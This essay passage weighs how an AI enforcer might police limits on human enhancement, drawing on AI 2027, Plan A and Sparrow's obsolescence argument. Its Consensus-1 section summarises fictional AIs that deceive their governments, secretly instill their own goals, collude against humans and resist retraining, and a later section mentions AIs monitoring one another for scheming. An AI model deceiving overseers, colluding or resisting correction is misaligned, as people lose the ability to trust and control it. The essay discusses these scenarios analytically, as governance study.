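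### Extra time to study

An AI can easily recognise a request for 20 IQ points, and almost as easily a request to run ten times faster when nobody is looking. But Anna could also ask the AI to do her cooking, cleaning and paperwork, as her neighbours do, and study textbooks in the time she saves. If she saves three hours a day, she gains about 1,100 hours a year, and in a little over three years she has the 3,600 hours that a British bachelor's degree nominally takes.

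The AI could ask what the time is for, but Anna can lie, or she may really want a rest and take up chemistry later. It could look at results instead, but then it would have to track what everyone learns and how they spend their evenings. Most people would also say that Anna does nothing wrong by reading chemistry in her free time.

A quota would be simpler. Everyone could have the same number of hours of AI help each week, and the AI would only have to count them. Anna might still get ahead by studying while Ben gardens, but he could do the same. The quota would be hard on people who need more help, such as the parents of a disabled child. To make exceptions for them, the AI would have to ask about their private lives.

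### Consensus-1

*AI 2027* also describes an AI designed to enforce an agreement. In both endings, the United States and China replace their most powerful AIs with a jointly designed one named Consensus-1. The scenario is a forecast, and its authors don't recommend it.

In the more hopeful ending, an American and a Chinese AI negotiate a treaty in July 2028. Neither trusts the other, so they design an AI called Consensus-1 to enforce the treaty even if someone later gives it conflicting orders or tries to retrain it. They also design chips that can run only Consensus-1. Both countries then replace their old chips at the same pace over several months, so neither can gain by backing out halfway.

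The countries don't have to find every old chip. Once Consensus-1 runs on a large majority of the chips on both sides, it controls so much military power that a government would have to win a civil war at home before it could attack the other country. This approach works better for a treaty against war than for a promise to forgo enhancement, because Anna could cheat by using a few leftover chips to run an AI that doesn't refuse secret requests.

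*Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft essay from the AI Futures Project, makes the case for such an enforcer. The United States and China can't trust each other's leaders to keep a promise forever, but they might trust an AI they had trained for the purpose. Because every new chip would run the enforcer, it could also help with the problem Gan found, that inspectors must search harder as chips accumulate.

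The weakness is that inspectors can more easily check which AI a chip runs than what goals that AI has. In the darker ending, both countries also replace their chips under international monitoring. But the AIs that designed Consensus-1 have secretly given it their own goals, and in 2030 it kills humanity with biological weapons and drones.

Even the more hopeful ending depends on deceiving one side. The Chinese AI has goals of its own and tells its government only about a decoy treaty. The real treaty lets the American AI overthrow that government in return for giving the Chinese AI a few percent more of the resources in space. When protests break out in China around 2030, the country's AIs sabotage the crackdown, and a bloodless coup leads to elections. No government would knowingly sign such a treaty, even if many readers would welcome the elections. Lie detectors might not help, since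 China wouldn't trust American ones and its own AI could sabotage Chinese ones.

The American government in this ending also has a superintelligent surveillance system. The system is mostly used to fight real crime, but that limit depends on the people in charge. Policing secret enhancement would require far more information about ordinary people than preventing wars.

### A veto over the gravest decisions

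Plan A, which Kokotajlo's group does recommend, gives AIs a narrower job after a longer trial. During the pause, expert-level AIs work on alignment in guarded data centres, where AIs from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to people. Ideally, this work produces an AI whose good behaviour researchers can prove mathematically.

Around 2040, governments hand AI what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer". Presidents and party leaders still make policy. But if one of them attempts a coup and tries to launch nuclear missiles for no reason, the AI that controls the missiles refuses.

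Alexander argues that once the AIs are trustworthy, the remaining dangers come from people who might break the deal or start a war. The handover would also remove Plan A's deadline of a decade or two. He thinks that with AIs guarding the deal, the world could wait until 2100 to build superintelligence if the AIs needed that long to make it safe. The scenario starts soon after 2040 mainly for the sake of the story.

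This proposal needs less surveillance than a ban on secret enhancement, because an AI that guards missiles doesn't need to know what people read in the evening. *Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes trusting AIs, in the sense that they could seize control if they chose, from letting them make the decisions. Giving AIs a veto over missiles still requires enormous trust, even though they would make few decisions.

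Humans may find it hard to keep control of policy under Plan A. The essay imagines a child king whose grand vizier runs the kingdom. The king can overrule him, but anyone who wants to know whether the kingdom will go to war should study the vizier. One reader added that a president who relies on an AI's briefings for every decision is already close to the king's position. Humans could therefore lose much of their control without anyone voting to give it up.

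People also disagree about how certain they should be before the handover. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* requires that the AIs not be scheming against people and that they be good enough at the important tasks, such as making the next generation of AIs safe. Under Plan A, people would wait until they were very certain that the AIs were trustworthy. Another reader of the AI Futures Project essay thought it might be right to trust the AIs even with a serious chance that they were scheming, if the alternatives were worse. That argument might make sense during an arms race, but it is a poor reason to end a pause that is working.

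A critic who had advised Kokotajlo's group objected that the scenario moves too fast. People begin to trust AIs in 2039 and hand over to them in 2040, which gives most citizens little time to understand what they are agreeing to. The objection seems right, and the problem seems easy to fix if the deal is holding, since Alexander's argument doesn't require the handover to happen that year.

### One guardian or several

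In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) gives a more general reason to want a single enforcer. He imagines digital minds that save money by hiring specialist programs to do their arithmetic, their talking and eventually their personal decisions. Minds that prefer to do these things themselves are less efficient and are outcompeted. Competition might eventually leave a rich and complex society in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom doesn't predict this, but he argues that if competition does lead that way, the only way to prevent it is a "singleton", a world with just one independent decision-making power at the highest level.

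A single AI would be the simplest guardian, but nothing could stop it if it had bad goals or made a serious mistake. Several AIs could check one another and still act as one if they all had to approve each request. If there were several suppliers instead, a secret request would need approval from only one of them.

Suppose each AI wrongly grants 10 percent of disguised requests and wrongly refuses 5 percent of honest ones, and that their mistakes are independent.

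| Arrangement | Disguised requests granted | Honest requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| One AI decides | 10% | 5% |
| Three AIs, any one can grant | 27% | 0.01% |
| Three AIs, all must agree | 0.1% | 14% |

Requiring all three to agree stops nearly every cheat, but it also turns away about one honest person in seven. Some of those turned away might have early dementia and want their memory back. They could appeal to a panel of neighbours, but then the neighbours would learn about the illness.

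The 0.1 percent is also too optimistic if the AIs share blind spots, as they might if companies train them in similar ways. They could even collude. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs have different goals but still make a deal against the humans.

### Who can change the rules

Consensus-1 resists any later order that conflicts with its treaty. That makes its promise believable but also makes a badly written treaty very hard to correct. If people can amend the treaty, the AI enforcing it is only as reliable as those people.

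Suppose a society of twenty groups requires all of them to approve a change. If each has a 95 percent chance of accepting a sound correction, the correction passes only about 36 percent of the time. If only three quarters of the groups had to approve, it would almost certainly pass, but three quarters could also vote themselves a privilege at the expense of the rest. A long delay before any change took effect would make such votes less tempting, but mistakes would also take longer to fix.

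In the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, some citizens want to ask the AI itself what the rules should be, while others object that it could persuade humanity of almost anything. Plan A has a related problem, because citizens could hardly challenge a bargain between AIs that nobody can explain to them. Alexander expects each country either to give its AIs its own values or to leave the choice to companies and individuals. The AIs would then settle any conflicts through "incomprehensible economic bargaining".

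### An enhanced rat race

Even a perfectly reliable AI needs to know what to refuse. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, argues that people could rationally choose an enhancement if it were available and still rationally prefer that nobody could have it. His argument depends on four premises:

- Enhancements improve about as quickly as phones and cameras do.
- People can't update the enhancements they already have.
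- Falling behind others eventually costs people more than the enhancement gives them in itself.
- Society remains competitive.

If these hold, each year's young adults have better minds than the last, and employers soon prefer the next group. People now spend 20 or 30 years near the peak of their abilities relative to others. That shrinks to two or three years in their early twenties, and longer lives make this worse by adding years spent behind. Parents also face a dilemma, because a child does better the longer they wait, until it is too late to enhance the child at all.

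This can hurt people who don't care about beating anyone, unlike an ordinary contest for rank. A person may want a better memory for its own sake and still lose a job to someone younger whose memory is better. Sparrow adds that people would keep regretting that they hadn't waited for the next version.

He doesn't argue for banning any particular enhancement, though he thinks his argument applies especially to genetic ones. Governments could restrict such enhancements by refusing to fund the research and by regulating the doctors who would provide them. An AI that supplied everything could restrict them by refusing to provide them.

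### Testing the premises

After this has gone on for decades, everyone starts their career ahead of most colleagues and ends it behind them. Suppose people work for 40 years and each year's new workers are g points abler than the previous year's. Someone then starts 20g points above the average worker and ends 20g points below. If being ahead feels as good as being behind feels bad, the good and bad feelings cancel out over a career, and people keep whatever else the enhancement gives them.

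Sparrow's conclusion therefore needs the decline to hurt more than the early lead helps. Suppose it hurts twice as much. The average lead in the first half is 10g and the average deficit in the second half is also 10g, so over a whole career the average loss is

(2 × 10g − 10g)/2 = 5g a year.

If the enhancement's other benefits are worth A points a year, people are better off with it only when A > 5g. If A is 8, they gain 3 points a year when g is 1 but lose 2 when g is 2.

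The speed of improvement therefore matters as much as Sparrow says. But if each generation also becomes healthier or enjoys life more, A rises over time while the loss stays at 5g, so later generations may gain more than they lose. His argument is strongest for abilities that are useful mainly for beating other people.

The premise that people can't update their enhancements holds for changes to an embryo, and perhaps for brain implants. Doctors prefer to fit cochlear implants in deaf children while their brains are still very adaptable, and other implants may have the same limit. The premise fails for an adult who can ask an AI for 20 IQ points this year and another 20 the next. Nobody would then be stuck with an old mind, but everyone would have to keep getting upgrades. Sparrow accepts that people who can simply update are in no danger of becoming obsolete.

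He also thinks people might accept a decline spread over three or four decades, because it would resemble ageing. A slow shared transition could therefore achieve much of what he wants without a permanent ban. In the example, a society that held g below A/5 could keep the enhancement and avoid the rat race.

Competition seems likely to survive even among rich and kind people. Sparrow points out that adults can't enjoy a game of bridge if a young child joins in, so they have a fair reason to leave the child out. People with much better minds might leave others out of their work and friendships for the same reason.

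### Shared benefits and a person's own mind

Allen Buchanan, another philosopher, argues that one person's enhancement can be worth more when others are enhanced too, much as a telephone is more useful when more people have one. Even people whose enhancements are out of date may then benefit from other people's. Sparrow accepts this but replies that people with different generations of enhancement may find it hard to work together.

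Buchanan's point is weaker in the world the LessWrong commenter imagined. If a superintelligence already does the medical research, 20 more IQ points for Anna won't bring a cure any sooner. The point is stronger for qualities that people value in each other, such as patience or remembering what a friend said last month. An AI could grant these to anyone who asked with little harm to their neighbours, although patience can also help someone win a promotion over others.

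Other critics think people should decide for themselves what happens to their own minds. Sparrow agrees that this is the right starting point, but says society may limit that freedom when using it harms others. The same person might choose an enhancement if it were available but also vote to take it off the market, much like Schelling's hockey players with their helmets. Someone has to decide which choice matters more, and Sparrow thinks a majority may.

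That reply is less convincing for limits on improving one's mind than for helmet rules. A person who wants to understand a difficult book, or to stop forgetting their children's birthdays, is asking for something more personal than a place on a team. The restriction is easier to defend when the members chose it and can move to a society that adopts AI faster, and would be much harder to defend if a worldwide enforcer left them nowhere to go.

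If an AI refuses to help, people can still improve themselves on their own. But if the AI is the only source of help, its refusal effectively bans any improvement they can't make alone. This most affects people who start with the least, which is why the LessWrong commenter thought it unfair to make people with low IQs stay that way.

### A floor and a ceiling

One compromise would let the AI raise people up to a shared ceiling but no further. Suppose IQ scores in a society of 1,000 people are normally distributed, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The AI will raise anyone below 115 to that score. People already above it keep their scores, because lowering them would be cruel. If everybody below the ceiling accepts, about 841 people will score 115 and 159 will score higher.

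This removes the most sympathetic reason for cheating, since nobody has to stay far behind. It may also make the agreement less likely to unravel, because the people who used to benefit least from it now benefit most. They don't need to hide anything, so the AI can help them openly.

But the ceiling also lets someone with a small secret advantage overtake more people. In the original society, someone who rose from 100 to 101 would overtake about 27 people. Under the new rule, someone who secretly rises from 115 to 116 overtakes more than 850. Neighbours wouldn't notice one point, though an exam that ranked everybody might reveal it. With the full 20 points that the commenter imagined, the cheat would rise from joint 160th to about 11th.

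People born above the ceiling keep their lead, and nobody else is allowed to catch up. Ben could fairly ask why Anna should be cleverer for life because of her genes when the AI could make them equal. If the society raised the ceiling to match its cleverest member, it would remove this unfairness, but also many of the differences that the commenter thought people rely on. Raising the ceiling a little each year would let others catch up gradually, but members would have to keep agreeing on the speed.

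The AI would also have to measure each person's existing ability. If it relied on a test and then added points, Anna, whose real level is 120, could score 100 on purpose, ask for the 15 points she seemed entitled to, and end up at 135. To prevent this, the AI might have to examine her mind directly, an intrusion many people would refuse.

Someone who turned down the offer would have a problem too. A person with an IQ of 100 is average in the original society, but would be near the bottom once most of their neighbours had accepted. The AI wouldn't force them to change, but employers and friends might soon expect it.
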